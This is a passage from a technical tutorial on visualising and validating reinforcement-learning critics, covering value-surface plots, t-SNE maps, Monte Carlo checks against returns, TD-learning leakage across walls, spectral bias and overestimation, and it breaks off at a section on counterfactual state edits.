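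With so many small surfaces, one can count how often a feature appears. When the internal water level was 0, the visible water added more value at low health than at full health in 85.63% of the states. An average could have shown the same direction of effect, but not the exceptions. The result is limited because all these states come from shortly before a successful drink. The edited variables can also contradict the rest of the state, which matters more when the edits are used to test whether the critic has learned a rule.

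### Building observations the network can use

A critic returns a number for any input of the right size, including inputs that correspond to no state. For the pendulum, the grid should therefore run over the angle, and the code should calculate the cosine and sine from it. A grid over the cosine and sine would consist almost entirely of impossible inputs, because their squares must add up to 1.

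The order of the sine and cosine also matters. Gymnasium's pendulum puts the cosine first, whereas *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) lists the sine first for its pendulum. Swapping the two turns an angle θ into 90° − θ, so the critic's peak for the upright rod appears at 90°, but the plot still looks smooth and plausible.

Some networks receive a stack of recent pictures so that they can infer velocity from the movement between them. The pictures must then match the velocity on the axis. At 4 rad/s, the pendulum turns about 11 degrees in one step of 0.05 seconds. Copying the same picture into every position in the stack describes a motionless pendulum, even where the plotted velocity is 4 rad/s. It is safer to start the simulator a few steps earlier and let it run into the desired state.

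Artificial stacks can cause errors in a critic's values even during training. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) studied agents that play Atari video games with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. At the start of a game there were no earlier pictures, so the program filled the stack with blank ones. They found that the networks gave these initial states wrong values.

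A recurrent network's value estimate has another input, the memory it carries from step to step, so the value for a given observation depends on what came before. Setting the memory to zero corresponds to the start of an episode, which makes it a poor choice for a state in the middle of one. One can instead play a short sequence that leads to each grid point, or use memories recorded along with the states, though a recorded memory may conflict with an observation that has been changed. If the plot changes a lot from one plausible memory to another, a single surface over the visible variables isn't enough.

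Many training programs also normalise observations by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The plotting code has to load and freeze those statistics. Suppose the pendulum's velocity had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 rad/s in training. A raw velocity of 6 rad/s should enter the network as 2. If the code skips this step, the network receives 6, which corresponds to a velocity of 18 rad/s, more than twice the simulator's limit.

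Rewards may be scaled as well. If training divided every reward by 200, an output of −2 means a value of −400 in the original units. If the scale drifted during training, the conversion is only approximate. Clipping can't be undone. In the Atari study, the program clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, so a bonus box worth 100 points in Pacman counted as much as a brick worth 1. States with a visible bonus box had low estimated values, as one would expect from a critic trained on clipped rewards.

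Some combinations of variables are physically impossible even though each value is within its own range. In Mountain Car, if the car stops when it hits the left wall, it cannot be at the wall and moving at full speed in either direction. It makes sense to leave such cells blank, because there is no correct value to compare the critic's output with.

Once the observations are ready, most computers can run the critic on a two-dimensional grid in one batch. Some actor-critic methods train a critic that takes both a state and an action. To plot a value for the current policy with such a critic, one can insert the action the actor would choose at each grid point. Inserting a fixed action, such as zero torque, instead plots the estimated value of taking that action once and then following the policy.

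### Marking where the agent has been

A value surface usually covers the whole rectangle, but the agent may have visited only part of it. Outside that part, the network's estimates are extrapolations and can be badly wrong. A visitation mask fades or hatches the grid cells that contain few recorded states. For a pendulum agent, a logarithmic scale for the visit counts works better than a linear one, since a good agent spends most of each episode in the few cells around upright.

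With more than two variables, the count must include only states whose values for the variables that aren't plotted are close to the slice's constants. Suppose again that an agent always has v = −2x. It visits every position between −0.5 and 0.5, but in the slice v = 1 it has visited only x = −0.5. A mask based on x alone would mark the whole middle of that slice as familiar. In a task with many variables, restricting the count this way may leave almost no visits, which is a good reason to use recorded states instead of a slice.

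The source of the recorded states also matters. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, point out that an analyst can control where an episode starts but not where the policy takes it. States from the final policy show where the agent goes now, while the critic's training data may include places that only earlier policies visited. If the training program kept its data, the mask should use that. Otherwise, running several saved versions of the agent gives a rough substitute. Starting the simulator from unusual states adds points to the plot but doesn't show that the critic trained on those states.

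### Choosing the colour scale

Plotting software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, so a few extreme cells can leave little contrast among the rest. Suppose nearly all of a pendulum surface lies between −400 and 0, but one corner contains an estimate of −1,600. With 256 shades, each shade then covers about 6 units instead of 1.6. One solution is to set the colour limits at, say, the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the values in visited cells and mark any cells beyond them. Contour lines at stated values also help, because following a line is easier than comparing two shades of green.

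Surfaces meant for comparison need the same colour limits. Nakamura and Shibuya's 2020 paper, the source of the graph method below, prints two heat maps for the same maze with different rewards. One scale runs from 0 to 1,000 and the other from about 20 to 100. A difference of 30 would take up 3% of the first scale and more than a third of the second, so the same colour change represents very different changes in value. When rewards differ that much, a shared scale would make variation in one map hard to see, and printed contour values are probably the better choice. For the difference between a critic and a reference surface, a scale with a neutral colour at zero separates overestimates from underestimates.

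### Following the value along a trajectory

When no pair of variables is good enough, one can plot the critic's output at each step of a recorded episode. Every state on the curve occurred in that episode, so there is no need to choose constants or averages for the other variables. Marking rewards and events makes the curve easier to read.

Naderi and colleagues did this for the Crafter agent, which earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The estimated value starts high and falls quickly as the agent collects achievements. By step 300, the agent has nearly all of them and the value is close to zero. It rises again briefly around step 610, when the agent finds a diamond.

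The flat stretch is consistent with a critic that correctly predicts the diamond. The agent has γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 310 steps away is worth only about 0.04, and an accurate value estimate at step 300 should be near zero.

The main weakness of a trajectory plot is that many variables change together. As the episode goes on, the agent fills its inventory and moves into caves, and fewer rewards remain. The network has no memory, so something in the current observation must lower the estimate, but the curve doesn't show what. Naderi and colleagues suspected the inventory and had to swap inventories between early and late states to test this. Smoothing can also hide a sudden drop, so it helps to show the raw curve behind the smoothed one, as they did.

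### Maps of hidden activations

Another way to show many states at once is to give each state a point on a two-dimensional map and colour the point by its value. The positions usually come from the activations of a hidden layer, so states that the network processes similarly should end up near each other.

Zahavy and colleagues made such maps for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game they recorded 120,000 states, each with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. They reduced these to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point's neighbours close to it. They coloured the points by estimated value and by features they extracted by hand, such as the ball's position or the submarine's oxygen. Clicking on a point showed the game screen for that state.

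In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. The map had separate clusters for states before and after the agent finished the tunnel. The value rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and peaked when it was clear, just before a run of quick rewards.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers. The map helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The agent's value estimates followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, but they did not rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six.

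These findings differ in how much they depend on the map. The network computes its value estimates without it, and one could check the result about divers by comparing average values in a table. The claims about separate clusters depend much more on t-SNE. Smooth colours are weak evidence of good organisation, because a standard DQN's outputs are a linear function of its last hidden layer, so states with nearly the same activations in that layer must have nearly the same values.

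### What distances on a map do not mean

To build a map, t-SNE first turns the distances d between points in the original space into similarities. For point i, the similarity of point j is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method adjusts the width σ_i for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves the points in two dimensions until their similarities there match the original ones as closely as it can.

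Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the similarities t-SNE computes, or the map, because the factor exp(−C/2σ_i²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

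Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that one cannot infer the strength of clustering from the map. They also show that tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different maps, and that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the others, so an unusual state may land inside an ordinary cluster. Earlier theoretical work shows that well-separated round clusters in the data do appear as separate clusters on the map, but clusters that look separate on the map may not be separate in the network.

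*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them. On a map of game states, a wide gap between two clusters does not mean that the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other, or that their values differ greatly. Readers have to get that information from the colours and the recorded transitions.

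Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, criticised the first Atari study, which two of them had written, because reading the maps by hand was tedious and lacked quantitative evidence. They grouped states automatically by their two map coordinates and estimated value, taking neighbouring time steps into account. They then estimated the transitions between groups and compared the values this simplified model implied with the network's own. This improves on reading the maps by hand, but the groups still depend on t-SNE positions. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recommends showing several runs of the projection so that viewers can see which clusters persist.

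Principal component analysis alone gives a simpler map. Without rescaling, it can only shorten distances, so points far apart on the map are also far apart in the original space, but points close together may differ in the dimensions it dropped. *Hume* (2025), which presents a robot-control model, uses it to plot seven-dimensional candidate actions coloured by estimated action value. The correct actions fell in high-value regions but not at the peaks. *Hume* presents this as proof that the critic had not overfitted to those actions. That inference seems too strong, because an inaccurate critic could produce the same picture.

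### A graph built from recorded transitions

*Topological Visualization Method for Understanding the Landscape of Value Functions* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 2020) describes RL Mapper, which divides the range of values into equal intervals. Within each interval, it groups states connected by recorded transitions, without using distances. Each group becomes a node, coloured by its average value, and an edge joins two nodes if the agent can move between some of their states.

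The first test was on a maze of 441 cells, where a heat map was available for comparison. The graph had 19 nodes. A chain of rising values led from the start to a reward of 1,000, and a second route to the same reward included a dip in value. This dip is easy to miss on a heat map because two neighbouring cells may have a wall between them.

They then used a taxi task whose four variables were the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's status and the destination. The graph split into four parts, one per destination, because the destination never changes during an episode. In each part, three routes joined into one, matching the three places where a passenger could be waiting. Between 5,000 and 10,000 episodes of training, the number of nodes fell from 88 to 46 as the values became smoother.

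The goal cells had values of about 1, far below the cells next to them. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal cell, so it never takes an action from there and the cell's stored value is never updated. A reader who expects the value to peak at the goal could easily mistake this for a failure. The method also needs states that recur exactly, or nearly so. One would have to divide continuous variables into cells first, and the choice of cells would affect which routes appear.

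### Interactive tools

Several tools combine these views so that an analyst can trace an odd patch of colour to the situation it represents. Vizarel shows a map of the agent's stored experience next to a plot of the episode each point came from. Larger points have larger TD errors. Hovering over a point displays a picture of the state, which is much easier to understand than a list of joint angles. Deshpande and colleagues, who built Vizarel, found that it needs enough recorded episodes to cover the state space.

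VISITOR, from Metz and colleagues, adds comparisons between agents and between stages of training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes PolicyExplainer, which displays the value function alongside the policy and answers questions about why the agent chose an action. PolicyExplainer requires state features that a person can interpret, so it suits a pendulum task better than one with pixel input.

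*RLLBC-Lib* (2026), a teaching library for reinforcement learning and learning-based control, plots grid worlds with each cell split into triangles, one per action, and prints the estimated action values in them at different points in training. *ORCAID* (2026) has an interface where the user can set any valid state of some Gymnasium tasks, such as a hopping robot, and see the picture change. It then displays a simple formula that approximates the agent's action in that region of the state space. The formula describes the policy, not the value function, but a similar interface would work well for a critic because it keeps the user from entering states that the simulator cannot produce.

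## Comparing the surface with real returns and tracing its errors

A well-drawn surface can still show wrong values. The most direct test is to start the simulator in a chosen state, let the agent act, and compare the return it collects with the critic's output. This Monte Carlo check requires a simulator that can start from any state but no reference surface, so it also works in tasks with too many variables for a grid.

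### Running the check

1. Choose the states to test. Some should come from recorded episodes, and some from places where the plot looks odd, such as both sides of a steep edge.
2. Start the simulator in one of these states, run the current policy, and add up the discounted rewards. The discount factor and the reward scale must be the same as in training.
3. Repeat this many times and average the returns.
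4. Subtract the average from the critic's output. A positive result means that the critic overestimates the state.

The returns must also come from the policy whose value the critic estimates. During training, a PPO agent samples its torques at random around a mean, and its critic estimates the value of that noisy policy. Many evaluation scripts switch the noise off, which usually raises the returns and can make an accurate critic look too pessimistic.

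Episode length also affects the measured return. Gymnasium stops a pendulum episode after 200 steps, but the task has no end. With γ = 0.99, the penalties after step 200 could lower the return by up to another 218. They would lower it by almost nothing if the agent has balanced the rod by then, and by 132 if the rod hangs at rest. After 736 steps, the remaining penalties would lower the return by less than 1 in every case.

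The average return of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single returns. If σ is 50, the standard error is 5 with 100 runs, 1 with 2,500 runs, and 0.5 with 10,000 runs. Testing all 10,201 points of the pendulum grid with 2,500 runs each would take about 25.5 million runs, so it makes sense to test a few hundred states at most.

The number of runs can also vary between states. Gymnasium's pendulum has no randomness in its physics, so returns from the same state differ only because of the policy's random torques. In most of the plane, these torques have little effect on the return. Near the slow edge of the band, a slightly weaker push can mean another full swing, so σ is much larger there. A pilot of 50 runs per state gives a rough estimate of σ. Where σ is 5, those runs are already more than enough for a standard error of 1.

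In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a stopping rule to set the number of runs per state for tasks that end in success or failure. They started with 128 runs and added 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was at most 0.08 wide or the total reached 256. A state with a 5% success rate reaches that width after 128 runs. One with a 50% success rate would need about 600, so sampling stops at 256 with an interval about 0.12 wide.

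*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a larger check, with 2,048 runs for each of 256 random state–action pairs from the agent's stored experience, or about 524,000 runs for one set of pairs. It summarises the errors by their median, which works well for comparing two training methods. The median is less suitable for reading a surface, because it would barely change if a critic were wrong by 200 in a tenth of the states.

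### The critic's error and the policy's shortfall

The reference surface is usually that of the best policy, not the current one. With Monte Carlo returns as well, one can split the critic's difference from it into two parts:

$$V_w(s) - V^*(s) = \left[V_w(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right] + \left[V^{\pi}(s) - V^*(s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the critic's error. The second is the amount the policy loses by not being optimal, and it is never positive. Suppose the reference value for a hanging pendulum is −300, the agent's average return is −340, and the critic's output is −345. The critic's output is 45 below the reference, with 40 of that due to the policy and 5 to the critic's error.

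*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) makes this three-way comparison on several control problems. Its histograms of the signed differences between the true value, the critic and the Monte Carlo estimate show that the last two mostly match well. In one problem, the actor's actions were much closer to optimal than in another, yet the gap between its returns and the true value was larger, so small errors in the actions don't guarantee a small loss in value. The paper also notes that the Monte Carlo estimates depend on the simulation's time step, so they are not an exact standard either.

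### Offset, slope and order

Two critics with similar average errors can differ a lot in how useful they are. The table compares three invented critics on four states:

| State | Mean return | Critic with an offset | Critic that is too flat | Critic with a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −40 | −50 | −50 |
| B | −50 | −80 | −70 | −10 |
| C | −100 | −130 | −95 | −100 |
| D | −200 | −230 | −145 | −200 |
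| Average error | | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 30 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The critic with the wrong order has the smallest root-mean-square error, but it is the only one that assigns B a higher value than A. The flat critic gets every comparison right, but the differences between its values are half their true size.

Suppose an action takes the agent from B to A with a reward of −40 and no discounting. The TD error should be −40 + (−10) − (−50) = 0, since the action is exactly as good as expected. The critic with the offset also gives 0. The flat critic gives −20 and the misordered one gives −80, so a PPO update based on either of these TD errors would make the action less likely.

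In tasks that end, an offset does distort the last action's TD error. That action leads to a final state with a fixed value of 0, so the offset no longer cancels. An offset of −30 makes this TD error 30 too high.

*Tractable Defense against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networked Settings* (2026) measures errors in ranking separately from errors in the values themselves. It counts an "order violation" whenever its approximate value function ranks two candidate choices differently from the true one, then divides the count by the number of pairs. An approximation with poor values but few violations should lead an optimiser to nearly the same choice as the true function would. When Monte Carlo averages are used to estimate the true values, nearly equal pairs are better left out. If each average has a standard error of 1, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4,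 so pairs less than 3 apart could be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

Li and colleagues split the squared error along an episode in a similar way. Let v_t be the critic's output at step t and q_t the true value, with bars for their averages over the m tested steps:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (v_t - q_t)^2 = (\bar v - \bar q)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \left[(v_t - \bar v) - (q_t - \bar q)\right]^2$$

The first term measures the offset, and the second measures the error in how the value changes during the episode. For the four states above, the two terms are 900 and 0 for the critic with the offset, 0 and 1,262.5 for the flat critic, and 0 and 800 for the misordered one. The flat and misordered critics both have all their error in the second term, but a scatter plot of mean returns against the critic's outputs distinguishes them. A flat critic's points lie along a line with a slope greater than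 1, while a misordered critic's points scatter around the line of best fit.

### Why a small TD error is not enough

Training programs usually report the critic's loss, which in TD learning is the average squared TD error. This loss can't replace the Monte Carlo check because it measures whether successive estimates agree with each other, and they can agree even when they are wrong.

Write Δ(s) for the critic's error at state s. The average TD error at s, which researchers call the Bellman error, has the size of

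$$\Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

Suppose the critic is too high by 100 everywhere and γ = 0.99. The errors in the current value and the discounted next value nearly cancel, leaving a Bellman error of size 1. If another critic's error alternates between +1 and −1 from one step to the next, its Bellman error is larger, with a size of 1.99, even though its values are 100 times more accurate.

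*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) points out that one critic can have a smaller Bellman error than another at every state and action without having more accurate values at any of them. When γ is below 1, a Bellman error of exactly zero everywhere does imply correct values. If the error is at most 1 everywhere, the values can be wrong by at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. This guarantee is weak, and a training log doesn't provide it because the log covers only the states in the training data.

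A large TD error doesn't prove that the critic is bad, because even a perfect critic has non-zero TD errors on individual steps if the environment or the policy is random.

### How accurate critics are in practice

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured critics from PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The agents controlled walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each training round collected 2,048 steps and trained the critic towards a target equal to the old critic's estimate plus an estimated advantage. Ilyas and colleagues then tested the critic on state–action pairs held out from its training.

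The critic predicted the blended targets well on these new pairs, but its predictions were off by about 50% when compared with returns. Both errors were small on the training pairs. The critic had therefore solved its regression problem without learning the true value function.

Some of the 50% may be noise, since a single return differs from the true value by chance. Relative errors also depend on where zero lies on the value scale, so they would be of little use for Gymnasium's pendulum, where the value at the top is 0.

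Ilyas and colleagues also tested how much the critic helped its actor. The training program subtracts the critic's output from the return, which removes much of the noise from the policy update. They computed the update repeatedly from fresh data and measured how closely the results agreed, using three different functions for the subtraction:

- The agent's own critic.
- A near-true value function, fitted to the returns of 5 million state–action pairs from the current policy. This is over 2,000 times the data in one training round.
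- Zero, which means no subtraction at all.

For the Walker2d and Hopper robots, the near-true function gave much more consistent updates than the critic. The critic was noticeably better than using zero in its place, though the difference looked small with the usual 2,000 or so samples. Agents trained without a critic still collected almost ten times less reward. An inaccurate critic can therefore be very useful for training, so an agent's good performance is poor evidence that its value surface is accurate.

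Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, tried to improve the critic directly. At regular intervals, their program makes several copies of the critic and adds small random changes to the weights of half of them and large ones to the rest. It tests the copies on recorded data and keeps the one with the smallest error. The large changes helped mainly early in training, while the small ones helped throughout.

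They checked the critics every 100,000 steps against the returns of 1,000 complete episodes. PPO critics with the search had consistently lower errors, and the policy updates agreed more closely with each other. Over 25 runs per method, the average return rose from 2,287 to 2,878 on Hopper and from 4,333 to 5,403 on a four-legged robot called Ant. On Swimmer, it rose only from 80 to 86. This supports the view that inaccurate critics were limiting the agents' performance, although the random changes may also have helped in other ways.

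When the comparison uses single returns, the average squared error includes the variance of the returns. If their standard deviation σ is 50, even a perfect critic has an average squared error of 2,500. This error can show which of two critics is better on the same returns, but not how far either is from the true values.

### Leakage across walls

The next step is to find the cause of any error the check has revealed. A common cause is a sharp drop in the true value function that the network cannot reproduce. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, showed that TD learning spreads the resulting error to places where the network could easily have been accurate.

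Their agent moves at random on a map 400 units wide and 300 high, in steps of 20 units. It cannot cross walls and receives a reward of 30 in small circular zones. One map is an S-shaped corridor with two reward zones. Another has two separate rooms with a reward zone only in the lower one, so every state in the upper room has a true value of zero. The network's only input is the agent's coordinates, so two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same input, even if no path connects them.

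For each map, they recorded 100 random walks of up to 2,000 steps and trained the same kind of network by Monte Carlo regression and by TD learning, with γ = 0.99. For the reference surface, they simulated 1,000 walks from every point of a grid and averaged the returns.

The errors mostly stayed in narrow strips along the walls with Monte Carlo regression but extended much further with TD learning. TD learning overestimated values in the upper room and seemed to underestimate them in the lower one, as if the upper room's zeros had spread into it. On the S-shaped map, values in the middle corridor should have been close to zero, but the higher values behind both of its walls made the estimates too high.

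A chain of states shows how far such an error spreads. The states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, leading away from a wall. From any state after 0, the agent steps away from the wall with probability p and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero. But the high values behind the wall keep the network's output at state 0 fixed at some positive number α.

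TD learning stops changing the other estimates when each one equals its own average target:

$$v(s) = \gamma\left[\,p\,v(s+1) + q\,v(s-1)\,\right]$$

Try a solution in which the error shrinks by the same factor r at every step, so that v(s) = α r^s. Substituting this and dividing by α r^(s−1) gives

$$p\gamma\, r^2 - r + q\gamma = 0$$

This quadratic has two solutions. The larger one is above 1 and would make the estimates grow without limit, which can't happen if they start out bounded. That leaves

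$$v(s) = \alpha\, r^s, \qquad r = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

For an agent that steps away from the wall 40% of the time, the result depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | r | Error left after 10 states | States until the error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.956 | 64% | 15 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 95% | 140 |

Monte Carlo regression would give a value of zero at every state after state 0, because every return from those states is zero. The TD solution has zero Bellman error at the same states, so the TD loss there would not reveal the problem.

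How far the error spreads also depends on which way the agent tends to move. If it steps away from the wall 60% of the time instead, r falls to 0.637 at γ = 0.99, and only about 1% of the error is left after ten states. The agent rarely gets back to state 0, so the wrong estimate there has little effect on the others.

Penedones and colleagues explain the spread with a result by Yann Ollivier. When every move is as common as its reverse, as in their random walks, TD learning minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The average squared error has a weight of 1 − γ, and a measure of how much the error changes from one step to the next has a weight of γ. At γ = 0.99, the error itself has a weight of only 0.01, so a gentle slope of wrong values adds less to the sum than a single sharp jump.

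The chain is idealised, since a real network's output beside a wall is not completely fixed. Their network was small (at most 30 units per layer), and a larger one might blur the walls less. But when they moved the corridors of the S-shaped map apart before feeding the positions to the network, TD learning gave sharp boundaries and much smaller errors. This supports their explanation, because the learning rule had not changed.

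If the critic overestimates states just below the steep slow edge of the pendulum's surface, TD learning passes the error on to the states that lead there. When the motion is predictable, the error is multiplied by γ at each step back, so at γ = 0.99 about 90% of it remains after ten steps. A plot of critic minus returns should therefore show streaks running back from the edge along the rod's paths. In a maze with a random agent, the same problem looks like a haze of errors on the wrong side of a wall.

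### Slow learning of fine detail

Neural networks usually learn the broad shape of a function long before its fine detail, a tendency known as spectral bias. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) demonstrated it on a task with a single state variable between 0 and 1. The reward equals the state, and each of the two actions moves the agent to a new state according to its own zigzag function with ten random corners. The optimal value function is jagged despite these simple rules, because each further step applies another zigzag function to the result of the last.

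A four-layer network with 400 units per layer missed much of this detail after 400 passes through the data. Training the same network directly on the true optimal values worked no better, so TD learning was not the cause. Making the network three times as deep didn't help either. After 2,000 passes, however, the original network fitted well, so it could represent the function and had just needed more training.

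In the theory behind this, the error is a sum of smooth and jagged components. In very wide networks, each component shrinks exponentially at its own rate, and the jagged ones shrink slowest. For example, a component that shrinks by 0.2% per pass is at 45% of its original size after 400 passes and 2% after 2,000.

Yang and colleagues address this by replacing the first layer with Fourier features, which are sines of weighted sums of the inputs, with weights that start out random. A four-layer network with these features fitted the function perfectly in 400 passes. Fourier features also make each update change the output at fewer other states. This helps near an edge, but it may make the values between widely spaced data points less reliable.

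Many agents compute TD targets from a delayed copy of the critic, called a target network, to keep training stable. In the same experiment, the Fourier network trained with a target network learned a value function with the right shape, but its values were off by a large constant. This offset disappeared without the target network. This is probably because a constant error shrinks only by a factor of γ each time the target network catches up with the critic. At γ = 0.99, 37% of the error would remain after the target network had caught up 100 times.

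On a pendulum plot, a critic that learns detail slowly would round off the ridge and turn the slow edge into a ramp. Its values would be too high at the foot of the ramp and too low at the top. The true surface has creases and steep edges in known places, so those are the ones to compare first.

Li and colleagues, who mainly study critics of language models, found a similar flattening in FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes, where a cell's value is the chance of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the maze while keeping the training settings the same, the critic's map became smoother and less accurate.

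They suggest two causes. The only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, so every state in an episode has the same training target, R. The average squared error over the T steps then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the episode, even where the true value changes. Neighbouring states also produce very similar updates, so a long episode contains less information than its length suggests. This similarity was measured in language models, not in the maze.

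The penalty can't fully explain the flattening. Over many episodes, the average outcome from each state is its true value, and a critic that outputs those averages has the lowest total error. Flattening should therefore shrink with more data and training. This fits the setup, in which the maze grew but the training settings stayed the same.

One can tell blurring from leakage by training the same network directly on the reference surface for the same number of updates. If the result is just as blurred, the network needs more training or better input features. If it is sharp, the TD targets are the problem.

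### Values where there was no data

The critic extrapolates in regions the agent never visited, and its values there may look sensible. A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their input, eventually extrapolates in a straight line, so a slope at the edge of the data can continue until the values are impossible. A network of tanh units, which level off, tends to produce a plateau instead. For a well-trained pendulum agent, the unvisited regions are likely to be the corners of the plot where the rod spins fast.

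Having very little data from a region can be worse than having none, because the agent may act on the wrong values. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) compares a PPO critic with the true value function in Four Rooms, a small grid world. The critic overestimated values in the bottom room and along the leftmost wall, which the agent rarely visited, and the policy there got worse. Later updates steered the agent away from these regions, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. Around the 80th round of training, the agent lost some of what it had learned.

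In a modified version of PPO, the critic evaluates one fixed policy while a second policy explores and collects data. The fixed policy changes only once the value estimates have settled. In Four Rooms, this reduced the overestimation, and the agent found the optimal policy. This result suggests that missing data, rather than the network's size, caused the original errors.

The experiment also shows why an average error should specify which states it covers. A critic can be accurate on the states its current policy visits and still be wrong on those the next policy will visit. The error is therefore worth reporting separately for familiar and rarely visited states, which the visitation mask can separate.

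A quick test is to train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their surfaces. The surfaces should agree where the data determines the values, and none of them is reliable where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Starting the simulator in the region in question gives a firmer answer, because the policy still chooses an action there and its return defines a true value.

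### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Q-learning uses its highest action value estimate in every target, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose every action in a state has a true value of 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate averages 5.6 with two actions, 15.4 with ten, and about 19 with the 21 torques of the pendulum grid.

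The error can also build up, because the inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous state. If two-action states follow each other forever and fresh errors of the same size keep appearing, the average overestimate b settles where

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 5.6)$$

With γ = 0.99, b is about 560. Real training should do better than this, since more data reduces the errors.

Actor-critic methods can have the same problem without an explicit maximum. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as torques, trains the actor to choose whatever action the critic rates highest, which favors actions the critic overestimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compares the critic's estimate at the start of an episode with Monte Carlo returns averaged over 25 episodes. DDPG's critic noticeably overestimated the returns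 in most of the MuJoCo tasks. In a version with a more conservative critic, the estimates were mostly below the returns after an initial phase, and the agent earned higher returns than DDPG in the harder tasks.

TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates for the targets, as Marchesini and Amato describe. This can make the learned values too low, so a TD3 surface needs the same check.

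PPO trains its critic on the rewards and estimates that follow the policy's own actions, and the target doesn't take a maximum over actions. So if the critic's values are too high, the cause is more likely to be leakage, missing data or an outdated policy. For the pendulum, any value above 0 is an error, whichever method trained the critic.

On a plot, this overestimation should be strongest where several actions are about equally good and data is scarce. One can test for it by training two critics on separate data, then using the first to pick the best action and the second to estimate that action's value. Because their errors are independent, picking the action the first critic rates highest does not favor actions that the second overestimates. If the second critic's values are clearly lower than the first's, taking the maximum was inflating the first critic's surface.

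### From symptom to cause

The table applies to a plot of the critic's output minus the average return, except where it refers to the reference surface. Several causes can act at the same time, so it helps to run the quick checks first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Random speckle | Too few runs per state | Use four times as many runs; the speckle should halve |
| The same error everywhere | Wrong reward scale in the plotting code, or an offset that training has not yet removed | Check the units, then keep training the critic with the policy fixed; a training offset should shrink |
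| Error that starts at a wall or edge and fades over many steps | Leakage through TD targets | Retrain the same network on Monte Carlo returns; only a narrow strip should remain |
| Rounded ridges and edges that have become ramps | Slow learning of fine detail | Fit the same network to the reference surface, first briefly and then for longer; only the long fit should be sharp |
| Large errors only in rarely visited regions | Too little data | Add training episodes that start there; the errors should shrink |
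| Values too high where actions are nearly equal | Maximum over noisy estimates | Let a second critic, trained on separate data, value the chosen action; the excess should mostly disappear |
| Critic matches the returns, but both are below the reference surface | The policy is not optimal | Run the reference policy from the same states; its returns should be higher |

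## Testing whether the critic has learned a rule by editing states

Comparing the critic's values with real returns shows whether they are right, but not which features of the state they depend on, because many features occur together in recorded episodes. If a Crafter agent only ever reaches diamonds with an iron pickaxe, the tool for mining them, a critic could value those states accurately by responding to the diamond alone. To test whether the value also depends on the pickaxe, one can remove it from a recorded state, leave everything else unchanged, and run the critic again. This counterfactual edit changes the input but not the network's weights.

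### From a rule to a count

Naderi and colleagues turned such edits into a test of whether a critic has learned a given rule:

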